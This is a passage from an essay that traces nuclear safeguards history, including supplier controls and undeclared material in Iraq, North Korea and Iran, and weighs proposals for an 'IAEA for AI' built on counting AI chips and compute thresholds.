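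The Chinese test came before the NPT and added to the pressure for it. India tested when the treaty was already in force, and governments used trade to make it stricter and bring more countries in. This was quicker than negotiating a treaty, which needs the consent of the countries it will restrict, because the seven exporters in the London group could change their sales conditions without asking their customers. The group agreed on its guidelines 18 months after India's test, while the NPT opened for signature almost four years after China's.

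The Indian test also embarrassed the exporters. China had made its uranium in its own plant, which the Soviet Union had helped to start, while India had used equipment from two Western governments that were promoting the NPT. The exporters could fix part of that problem by changing what they sold, but that did little to restrain India, which already had a reactor, a reprocessing plant and trained engineers. George Vest, who ran the London talks for the State Department, acknowledged that the guidelines could not stop a country from developing the technology on its own.

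### Complaints of a cartel and India's exemption

Many developing countries resented the London group as a cartel of rich countries that met in secret to decide what others could buy. They also argued that its guidelines conflicted with the NPT, which promised its members civilian nuclear technology in return for giving up the bomb. Under the guidelines, exporters were to hold back enrichment and reprocessing plants even from NPT members that had accepted full inspection. In November 1975 the group discussed inviting customer countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but did not decide to do so. It published its guidelines partly to answer the charge of secrecy. At the NPT's 1980 review conference, developing countries complained that the promised technology had not arrived, and the meeting ended without a resolution.

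The exporters' best defense was that without common rules, a customer could go to whichever seller asked for the fewest safeguards. In their letters to the IAEA, they said they wanted to remove safeguards from "the field of commercial competition." Unlike the members of an ordinary cartel, they also kept competing to sell reactors. But these points do not answer the complaint about enrichment and reprocessing technology, which the exporters were withholding from countries that had kept their side of the bargain.

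The group later made an exception for India, the country whose test had led to its creation. India tested again in 1998, openly had nuclear weapons and still refused to join the NPT, so the rule adopted in 1992 barred it from most nuclear trade. In July 2005 President George W. Bush promised India full civilian nuclear cooperation, which required changing American law and the group's guidelines. The group agreed to an exemption in September 2008. On October 8 Bush signed the law approving an American agreement with India, and the agreement came into force on December 6, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2009).

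India had to accept a new IAEA safeguards agreement for civilian plants, but it could keep its weapons and the plants that served them outside inspection. It got access to the nuclear market without joining the treaty, although Canada and the United States had told Italy, Japan and South Korea in the 1970s that they needed to join to be sure of supplies.

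## Undeclared material in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

India made its first bomb from plutonium that the IAEA had no right to inspect. Iraq, North Korea and Iran had all joined the NPT, so they had to give the agency a list of all their nuclear material. Each government left something off its list. North Korea's was the only omission that inspectors discovered mainly by examining what the government had declared.

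### Correct and complete declarations

A declaration is correct if the listed material is there in the stated amount, and complete if the government has nothing else to declare. Suppose a government lists 100 kg of uranium in a store and keeps another 20 kg undeclared in a tunnel. Its declaration is correct but incomplete. Inspectors who weigh the contents of the store will find 100 kg, so the MUF will be zero.

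Material accountancy tests correctness directly. It tests completeness only where the hidden material has affected the declared accounts, for example when a country reports importing less uranium than the exporter reports shipping. The agency can also calculate roughly how much plutonium a reactor should have made and compare that with the declared amount. But a government that mines its own uranium and enriches it in a secret plant can leave the declared accounts untouched. (A hidden data center would be the same kind of problem for anyone counting AI chips.)

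### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969, and for two decades the IAEA reported nothing wrong with the country's accounts. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research center and found all the highly enriched fuel for its research reactors in place.

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq in April 1991 to give up any material for nuclear weapons and let IAEA inspectors go wherever they needed to. No safeguards agreement gave inspectors such powers, and Iraq accepted them only because it had lost the war. In late June, a team following an American intelligence tip photographed trucks leaving a military site near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The trucks carried parts of calutrons, machines that use large magnets to separate uranium isotopes. The magnetic field bends the path of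 uranium-235 slightly more sharply than that of uranium-238, so the two land in different collectors. American engineers had enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb this way but then abandoned the method because it was slow and used a great deal of electricity, and few people were looking for it in 1991.

In July Iraq admitted having the calutrons and working on centrifuges and chemical enrichment. In September inspectors found documents on bomb design in Baghdad. When the inspectors refused to hand the documents back, Iraqi officials held 44 inspectors in a parking lot for four days. The program had cost billions of dollars but had made only a little over a kilogram of low-enriched uranium and a few grams of plutonium.

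Some of this work took place in buildings next to the ones the IAEA was inspecting (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*). At Tuwaitha, Iraqi scientists developed calutrons and separated their plutonium in buildings that inspectors did not visit. They built a larger calutron plant at Tarmiya, which Iraq never declared.

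Rosenthal and colleagues, who wrote for the US Department of Energy, mostly blamed the safeguards system and only partly how the agency ran it. Routine inspections were limited to agreed points in declared plants, and Iraq had to report very little about its other nuclear work. Under the usual rule, a government had to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could legally build most of an enrichment plant before declaring it. The agency could have asked for a special inspection, but it needed a reason to suspect a particular place, and the intelligence services it relied on had not told it about the calutrons.

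Iraq also planned to divert declared material. In 1995, after the defection of Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons program, Iraq admitted that it had started a crash program in 1990 to extract the highly enriched uranium from its reactor fuel, enough for perhaps one bomb. Inspectors came only about twice a year, so Iraqi engineers hoped to do much of the work between visits. Allied bombing in January 1991 stopped them, and inspectors later accounted for the fuel. The risk of discovery did not deter a government that was expecting a war, which makes Iraq a counterexample to Rosenthal and colleagues' claim that safeguards have proven effective in deterring diversion from declared stocks.

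### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not take effect until April 1992. In its first report that May, it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly a ninetieth of a significant quantity. It said it had extracted the plutonium in 1990, in a single experiment with damaged fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon.

Inspectors wiped surfaces in the reprocessing plant and took samples of plutonium and waste. Laboratories could use these samples to work out when the North Koreans had separated the plutonium. Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again from near zero. After one year about 5% of the plutonium-241 has turned into americium, and after three years about 14%.

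The samples' ages indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. If its declaration had been true, all the samples would have had the same age. The isotopes in the waste also did not match those in the declared plutonium, so some of the waste must have come from separating undeclared plutonium. The evidence proved that the declaration was false, but did not show whether grams or kilograms were missing. American intelligence analysts thought North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

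The agency hoped to learn more from two places at Yongbyon that appeared to hold reprocessing waste. North Korea said they were military sites unconnected to its nuclear program. American satellite photographs showed that workers had covered one with earth and planted trees on it. On February 9, 1993, the Director General, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection of both. It was the first time the agency had tried to use this power against a government's wishes. North Korea refused, and on March 12 it announced it would leave the NPT.

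The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on April 1 and reported it to the Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions. China, which could have vetoed sanctions, abstained even on the request. In June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

A year later North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor. Inspectors wanted to set some aside, because the rods' composition and position in the core would have shown whether they were the original fuel or replacements for rods that North Korea had secretly reprocessed. The operators removed the rods in a way that destroyed this evidence. The rods contained roughly 25 kg of plutonium, or about three significant quantities.

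The United States considered bombing Yongbyon but instead made a deal with North Korea, the Agreed Framework, in October 1994. North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze, but North Korea did not have to let them settle the question of the missing plutonium until construction of the new reactors was well advanced, which never happened. The deal collapsed in late 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and, in October 2006, tested a bomb.

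### The Additional Protocol

The Iraqi discoveries led the IAEA to review its whole system. In 1992 the Board decided that governments should describe a new plant as soon as they decide to build it. The agency wanted new legal powers for most of the other changes. A committee of member states negotiated these between July 1996 and April 1997, and the Board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997. The table shows what the protocol adds to a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

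| | INFCIRC/153 alone | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What governments report | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Also uranium mines, research without nuclear material, manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, exports of specialized equipment and plans for the next ten years |
| Access at a declared site | Agreed strategic points during routine inspections | Any building on the site |
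| Access elsewhere | Special inspections, if the government agrees or the Board decides they are urgent | Other places, if the agency has a question or finds an inconsistency |
| Notice | 24 hours to a week for most routine visits | 24 hours, or as little as two for a building on a site where inspectors already are |
| Environmental samples | Places where inspectors already have access | Also places outside declared plants |

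Environmental sampling was the most powerful of the new tools. Enrichment and reprocessing release tiny particles that are very hard to clean up completely, so inspectors wipe walls, floors and equipment with cotton cloths, or collect soil, water and plants. The agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf can analyze the isotopes in femtogram amounts of material, according to a short item in the *IAEA Bulletin* (2007). A femtogram of uranium is about 2.5 million atoms. A particle of uranium enriched to 60% shows that somebody enriched uranium to that level, even if the rest of the uranium is gone.

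A particle of enriched uranium does not show how much uranium there was or who enriched it. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran. Iran said they came from contaminated centrifuge parts it had imported, and later tests on parts from Pakistan largely supported this. Inspectors also have to know where to take samples, and they increasingly choose places using commercial satellite images and information from governments. The images can show a new road or a fresh layer of earth, but not what is happening inside a building or tunnel.

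Governments weakened the protocol during the negotiations. The IAEA had once proposed that they report both exports and imports of sensitive equipment and that the agency verify the reports. Under the final text, they routinely report only exports, and the agency does not systematically verify the reports. The lists of equipment to be reported also leave out dual-use goods and equipment for making the bomb itself. Rosenthal and colleagues credit the agreement largely to American leadership and to the willingness of all five nuclear-armed members to accept at least part of the protocol. It also helped that a defeated Iraq had no influence in the debate.

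Joining the protocol is voluntary. In March 2009, Argentina, Brazil, Iran and three other NPT members with more than one nuclear facility had still not adopted it. The agency's strongest assurance is that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, and it can give this assurance only where the protocol is in force.

### Did the 1971 rules already require completeness?

Lawyers disagree about whether the IAEA needed the Additional Protocol to look for undeclared material. Laura Rockwood, formerly the agency's chief safeguards lawyer, argues that INFCIRC/153 already required it to. The text gives the agency a "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful use, and in 1995 the Board endorsed the principle that safeguards should check that states' declarations are both correct and complete.

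Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014) takes the opposite view, objecting that a history Rockwood relies on covers little of what governments other than the United States thought in 1971. It also quotes a later volume of the Rosenthal study, which found that during the 1990s both the agency's staff and its members either wanted explicit new authority or assumed they needed it. The study notes that some of the Board's actions suggested the agency might already have the authority, but concludes that the protocol's existence suggests otherwise "politically, if not also legally." On this view, governments would hardly have spent years negotiating powers the agency already had.

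But the study offers another explanation for why they did. The negotiators put everything into one document to avoid a debate, which could have been long and inconclusive, about which measures needed new authority. The history of 1971 also supports Rockwood on the main point, because the drafting committee rejected South Africa's proposal to limit inspectors to reported material. In 1993, four years before the protocol existed, the Board backed Blix's request in North Korea under the old rules. INFCIRC/153 seems to have given the agency the duty to check completeness but few ways to do it.

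The dispute still matters because Iran never brought its protocol into force. When the Board found Iran in non-compliance on June 12, 2025, it cited Iran's lack of cooperation since 2019 over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared locations. Inspectors had found uranium traces there. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) says Western officials suspect the traces came from a secret weapons program that ended in 2003. Iran was voluntarily applying the protocol when inspectors took the samples, but the Board based its finding on the ordinary safeguards agreement. If that agreement covered only declared material, the finding would have little legal basis.

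### Iran's stock before the strikes

When the first Israeli strikes hit on June 13, 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, or 98%. The agency estimated the other 8 kg mostly from the plants' past operating records.

Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Natural uranium has 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, and enrichment to 60% removes more than 139 of them, so most of the work of reaching weapons grade was already done. Iran also had about six tonnes enriched up to 5%, which was almost 14 times heavier but amounted to only about four significant quantities.

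The 60% stock is also easy to move. Iran kept it as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges use, which is a dense solid at room temperature. The whole stock would fill only about 130 liters, although Iran has to divide it among separate containers for safety.

The agency had good accounts of this material but was much less sure about the rest of Iran's program. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, and inspectors have had no access since then to the workshops that make centrifuge parts, so nobody outside Iran can say how many centrifuges it has. Iran also stopped following the 1992 rule on new plants. The IAEA says Iran is the only country with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement that does not follow this rule. On June 12, 2025, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but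 the strikes began and they could not go.

### What the agency knows in late 2026

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025. The strikes, which the United States joined on June 22, destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but nobody has shown that they destroyed the uranium. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the agency and Western governments believe most of the uranium enriched to 60% is intact. Diplomats said Iran had stored much of it in tunnels at Isfahan. In February 2026 satellite images showed regular vehicle activity around the tunnel entrance. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused.

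The agency has lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record from seals, cameras and visits that lets it rely on earlier measurements. It is normally required to check highly enriched uranium like this every month. To restore the record, inspectors would have to find the material and measure it again. If they found only 400 kg, leaving 41 kg missing, they could not easily tell whether the bombs had scattered the rest or someone had taken it. The missing material would contain almost exactly one significant quantity of uranium-235.

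Attempts to restore access have failed. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections, but Iran ended the agreement on November 20, the day the Board passed a resolution against Iran. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026), Grossi said inspections would go ahead. By September the two countries were exchanging strikes again, and the Board reported Iran to the Security Council.

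The agency's newest report, from November 13, 2026, describes almost no progress, and inspectors had visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant during the previous quarter. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know the new Isfahan plant's exact location, its status or "whether it contains nuclear material." The agency therefore cannot confirm that Iran's declared uranium is still in peaceful use or that Iran has no undeclared material.

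Iran's foreign ministry says that what others call non-compliance stems from the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Liechtenstein's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss inspections while the US president was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and asked the agency to keep its findings confidential.

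The attacks give Iran good reason to worry about who might learn where its uranium is, but they cannot explain the Board's original finding, which came a day before the first attack and concerned events since 2019. Bomb damage also cannot explain why inspectors have been visiting only Bushehr, because the agency lists 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 strikes did not affect, and Bushehr accounts for three of them. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board on November 19 that there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out of the bombed sites either (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

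### Inspection and enforcement

Some people conclude from these cases that inspection worked and that the failure was political. Brundage observes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that hardly anyone doubts the agency's main conclusions about Iran, yet "bombs are still falling". Brundage thinks the crisis might not have happened if the 2015 nuclear deal had survived. The deal limited enrichment so that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for a bomb. Inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying with the limits when the United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began enriching to 60% three years later.

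In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons program in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later, and their investigators found no revived program either. In North Korea, laboratory analysis exposed a false declaration within months of the first inspection.

Others conclude that inspection gives little security without enforcement. North Korea lost almost nothing when inspectors caught it, and it built a bomb. Iran accumulated uranium enriched to 60% while inspectors measured it and reported the totals. According to the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the IAEA's Statute required the Board to report Iran after finding it in non-compliance, but the Board held off for more than a year to give Iran another chance. By then Russia and China, which can veto sanctions,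 opposed reporting Iran. Even the sanctions that followed the Board's 2006 report had not stopped Iran from enriching uranium.

The two readings agree about most of the facts, and both accept that inspectors cannot make a government comply. The first reading fits declared material better than undeclared material. Inspectors followed Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% closely until the strikes, but they had found nothing wrong in Iraq before 1991, and they still cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has. Brundage also notes that inspections reveal little about intentions. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a bomb.

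The second reading is right that somebody has to act on what inspectors find, but the record does not favor doing so by force. The Agreed Framework kept North Korea's known plutonium plants closed for eight years, with inspectors on site. The strikes on Iran badly damaged its enrichment plants but left the agency unable to account for more than ten significant quantities of uranium. The governments that applied or supported the pressure on Iran now need inspectors to find out how much of that uranium is left.

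## Proposals for an IAEA for AI

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, wrote that AI far more capable than people would probably need something like the IAEA. They described an authority that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict releases, but only for projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. A few weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he would favor an AI agency modeled on the IAEA. According to Belfield (2024), the idea drew criticism at once, partly because nobody had worked it out in detail. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* sets out one of the fullest designs so far.

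### Promotion, standards and verification

Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would do the IAEA's three jobs, promotion, standard-setting and verification, for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.

To promote AI, the agency would help countries build skills and computing power. Membership would also bring access to chips, since a second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would have members export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's rules, much as the NPT restricts nuclear exports. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) has similar elements. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarizes it as three commitments: to regulate frontier AI at home, to share its benefits widely, and to withhold essential inputs from countries that do not take part. O'Keefe modeled the plan on Atoms for Peace, but the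 third commitment is closer to the nuclear exporters' guidelines of 1978. Countries could often get the benefits Eisenhower offered from other sources without inspection, but a united group of chip exporters might be able to prevent this with chips.

Altman's more recent proposals put more weight on standards. In July 2026 he called for a US-led forum that would set standards, analyze capabilities and risks, and give the technology to countries and companies that follow the rules. His models included the IAEA, aviation safety rules and international financial standards (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*). On September 23 he briefed the UN Security Council at its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He asked for common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight,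 so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning a standards body of their own, modeled on the self-regulatory body that oversees American brokers rather than on the IAEA (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*).

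Proposals differ most on verification. Belfield's agency would start by checking whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. Later it would monitor chips remotely, using cryptography to avoid revealing what they were computing, and inspectors might visit the largest data centers to check randomly chosen chips for tampering. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a body that would certify each country's regulation and leave national regulators to inspect companies. Japan wanted something similar from the IAEA in 1970, but the other governments insisted that the agency make its own measurements.

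At the Security Council, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier AI and check each other's commitments. He also suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, 2026, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*). In November Guterres urged the Council to work toward "credible and independent oversight" and common methods of verifying risks (Xinhua, 2026, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*).

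OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written by Altman and Brockman and published on November 30, 2026, proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. One proposed metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, but the company has not specified the first threshold (ai-today.org, 2026, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*). Inspectors would have to test the model itself to enforce such a limit. They could do that without counting the developer's chips, but only for models they knew about.

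### The argument in four premises

The case for building verification on a physical stock, as the IAEA does, depends on four premises:

1. Dangerous AI needs a scarce physical input.
2. Inspectors can count that input.
3. The count would reveal forbidden development.
4. Governments will accept the counting.

Belfield supports the first premise with evidence from the chip industry. Many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. That makes chips look like a better chokepoint than much nuclear equipment. But Belfield assumes that better AI will keep requiring more training compute, and concedes that the case would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or could spread training across many sites. The premise also covers only the making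 of a model, and someone who steals the finished weights does not need the chips that trained it.

The second premise is harder to satisfy than it looks. A factory can number chips because they are solid objects, but a hidden chip is harder to detect than hidden plutonium because chips do not give off radiation.

The comparison with plutonium is weakest on the third premise. Plutonium cannot be in a storeroom and in a bomb at the same time, so when inspectors find the full amount in the store, they know that none of it is in a weapon. A country can use a chip for forbidden training without removing it from its rack, and the inventory will still be correct. Counting chips can set an upper limit on how much training a country can do, but inspectors would also have to measure how the country used the chips to find out what training it did.

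On the fourth premise, Belfield relies on the kind of pressure that exporters used in the 1970s, when Canada would not sell South Korea a reactor until South Korea ratified the NPT. Advanced chips suit this well because they go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot rely on a stockpile. The pressure could work on chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but it would not work on the United States, which is one of the suppliers and home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

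The American government currently opposes the idea. The day before Altman's briefing, President Trump told the UN that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*). At the Council meeting, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, 2026, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*). China has less to lose from a cutoff because American export controls already limit its access to advanced chips, although Belfield's agreement would offer it a way to regain access. Belfield considers an agency of US allies without China more likely than one that includes it. Such an agency could set common rules for the allies but could not assure them that China was following those rules.

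Governments may accept other kinds of cooperation sooner. The Center on International Cooperation also describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. The deal shows that the two countries can agree on something, but not that either would let inspectors into its data centers.

### Objections and replies

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many treat the IAEA as a possible model, but most of those also stress its limits. Hatz left out works that didn't examine a nuclear case in enough depth, so the sample probably leans toward writers who find the comparison useful, which gives their doubts more weight.

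The most common doubt about an IAEA for AI is that AI is software, which spreads easily and changes quickly. Baker proposes verifying the hardware, which Hatz presents as a counterpoint to the skeptics. Belfield adds that training is a very physical process, and expected in 2024 that by 2030 the largest training run could use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. Verifying hardware is a good answer for training on that scale, but it does not help once a model's weights have been released or leaked. Hatz cites work by Girish Sastry and colleagues that finds no direct nuclear parallel to the release of a trained model.

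Critics also point out that private companies lead AI development, while governments built the first nuclear plants. This seems to be the least serious objection. By the time of the NPT, West Germany and Japan had private nuclear industries, and the IAEA made its agreements with their governments, which then had to make the companies cooperate. Belfield thinks frontier regulation could focus on 5 to 10 large companies. AI companies could still lobby against inspection, as West German industry did, and they have more to protect than most reactor operators.

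A further objection is that governments do not agree about the danger. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, notes that the atomic bombings made the nuclear risk obvious, while experts still argue about whether and when AI will threaten global security. Belfield replies that government testing of new models will supply the missing evidence. Governments are paying more attention to AI, but they still disagree about its danger. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's 2026 debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, yet Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax." Nuclear history also suggests that agreement would not be enough, since governments rejected strict control even after Hiroshima.

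Wasil is more concerned about enforcement. Besides Iran, he examines the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects countries under a separate treaty. It suspended some of Syria's membership rights in 2021 for violating the treaty, but Russia used its position on the Security Council to protect Syria from stronger measures. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the organization opened no official investigation of Russia. Wasil still thinks inspectors are worth having, because they give governments information from a trusted source. He adds that an AI agreement would only have to last until researchers learn how to control very advanced AI, which might take decades. By that standard, even the deal that closed North Korea's known plutonium plants for eight years was useful, though eight years might not be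 enough for AI.

Cutting off chips would be a stronger penalty than any the IAEA can impose. But the exporting governments, not the agency, would control it, and they would have to agree to use it against a good customer or an ally.

The replies are least convincing on speed. INFCIRC/153 came fourteen years after the IAEA was founded. Belfield expects a new generation of frontier models every one to two years, but says the proposed institutions may take years or decades to build. The proposed answer is to begin with small steps, such as joint testing by national institutes. These steps are sensible, but governments could not use them to verify a limit on AI if they needed one soon.

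Hatz argues that nuclear history is useful, partly as a warning, even where the IAEA is a poor template. In one work in the review, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They also conclude that rivals will see any AI plan that locks in one country's lead as unfair. Altman's US-led forum and Belfield's agency of US allies are both open to that complaint.

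### IAEA tools that need no measurable material

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for equivalents, for AI models and computing hardware, of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries. It rates how technically, institutionally and politically feasible each equivalent would be, and how soon it would be feasible. Several of the IAEA's tools do not depend on measuring nuclear material. The paper takes no position on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI.

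The IAEA keeps a database of public information about nuclear activities. Software searches the web for news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts, and adds new material twice a day. It tags each item by country and plant and estimates its relevance, and analysts then confirm or discard the item. Krawec rates a version for AI as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company. It could collect research papers, patents, announcements of new models and shipping records for chips.

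Krawec gives a medium rating to voluntary reporting. Some governments send the IAEA more than they have to, such as extra trade data or more frequent reports. AI companies already publish "system cards" describing a new model's abilities, risks and test results, and could add incidents, known misuse and summaries of the computing power used. Of the three tools that Krawec discusses in detail, the lowest rated is a confidential list of all the hardware in a data center, which is the closest equivalent of material accountancy. The obstacle is that no international body has the power to demand such a list.

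The IAEA tools that are easiest to copy are the ones the agency uses mainly as a supplement. A newspaper report about a new building is more useful to inspectors who can compare it with a government's declaration. Krawec therefore recommends combining public information, voluntary reports and outside checks. Even without declarations, public information might reveal a large unreported data center, but a company that wanted to hide a training run would leave it out of its voluntary reports.

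### Six tests for a stock worth counting

An agency that wants the stronger assurance an inventory provides needs a suitable stock to count. The nuclear record suggests six tests of whether a stock is suitable, and plutonium largely passes them.

| Test | Why it matters | How plutonium does |
|---|---|---|
| The stock is indispensable | If there is another route to the danger, a perfect count can miss it | A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so the IAEA counts both |
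| Inspectors can count it with a known error | They have to know how large a loss could escape them | They can estimate the error, but at a large reprocessing plant it could hide many bombs' worth |
| Nobody can copy it | A copy would leave the original in place and the accounts in order | More plutonium has to come from a reactor |
| It is dangerous above a stable threshold | If the dangerous amount keeps changing, last year's inspection goals no longer fit | Critics would lower the 8 kg figure to about 4 kg, but the amount does not shrink every year |
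| Few and visible producers make it | Inspectors have to know where to start | Reprocessing plants are few and hard to build, though Iraq and North Korea separated some plutonium in secret |
| Inspectors can check it without exposing legitimate secrets | Owners and governments will otherwise keep them out | Inspectors can measure what enters and leaves while the chemical process stays closed to them |

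The third test is easy to overlook because every nuclear material passes it. If a thief could copy 8 kg of plutonium and leave the original in its can, the seals would be intact and the material unaccounted for (MUF) would be zero.

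## Counting AI chips

Inspectors could count AI chips exactly, as they count fuel assemblies, because chips are solid, numbered objects. Chips also cannot be copied like files, so a country cannot quietly turn 10,000 declared chips into 20,000. It is harder to decide how many missing chips would matter and to find undeclared ones.

### Who makes the chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, measured by computing power. Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the rest. None of the four makes its own chips. They rely mainly on TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the finest circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Other firms, such as Super Micro Computer in California, then assemble the chips into servers, often eight to a server,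 and sell them to data centers.

Because the supply chain for AI chips is so narrow, inspectors could start at a handful of factories instead of searching the world for data centers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend this approach partly for that reason. They ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance, and assume that either government might put great resources into cheating.

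TSMC's records would not cover the AI chips that Huawei designs and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes with older equipment. These chips are slower than Nvidia's best, but American export controls give China a strong reason to make more of them. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) writes that controls on hardware are practical while so few manufacturers dominate the industry, and warns that this period is getting shorter.

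To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The research group Epoch AI put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025. Its *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. If the whole stock has grown at the same rate, it is now well over 30 million. Epoch also estimates that the largest data center, Colossus 2, had about 946 megawatts for its computers in September 2026, enough for nearly half a million chips if each uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power.

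These totals are estimates based on companies' revenues, prices and public statements, because nobody has counted the chips. Even a register that covered 99% of 15 million chips would leave out 150,000.

### How many chips matter

An agency seeking an equivalent of the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium would have to start from the amount of training it wanted to detect. The EU's AI Act already sets such a figure, placing extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶.

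Take 10²⁶ operations as the limit. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume that a chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second achieves 40% of that. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it performs:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million = 3.1 × 10²¹ operations

10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) = about 32,000 chips

A developer who could wait a year would need only about 8,000 chips. The bigger problem is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. The table shows how this changes the threshold. The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its server and cooling.

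| | Operations for the same result | Chips needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| One year later | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 8 megawatts |
| Two years later | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 | 1.3 megawatts |

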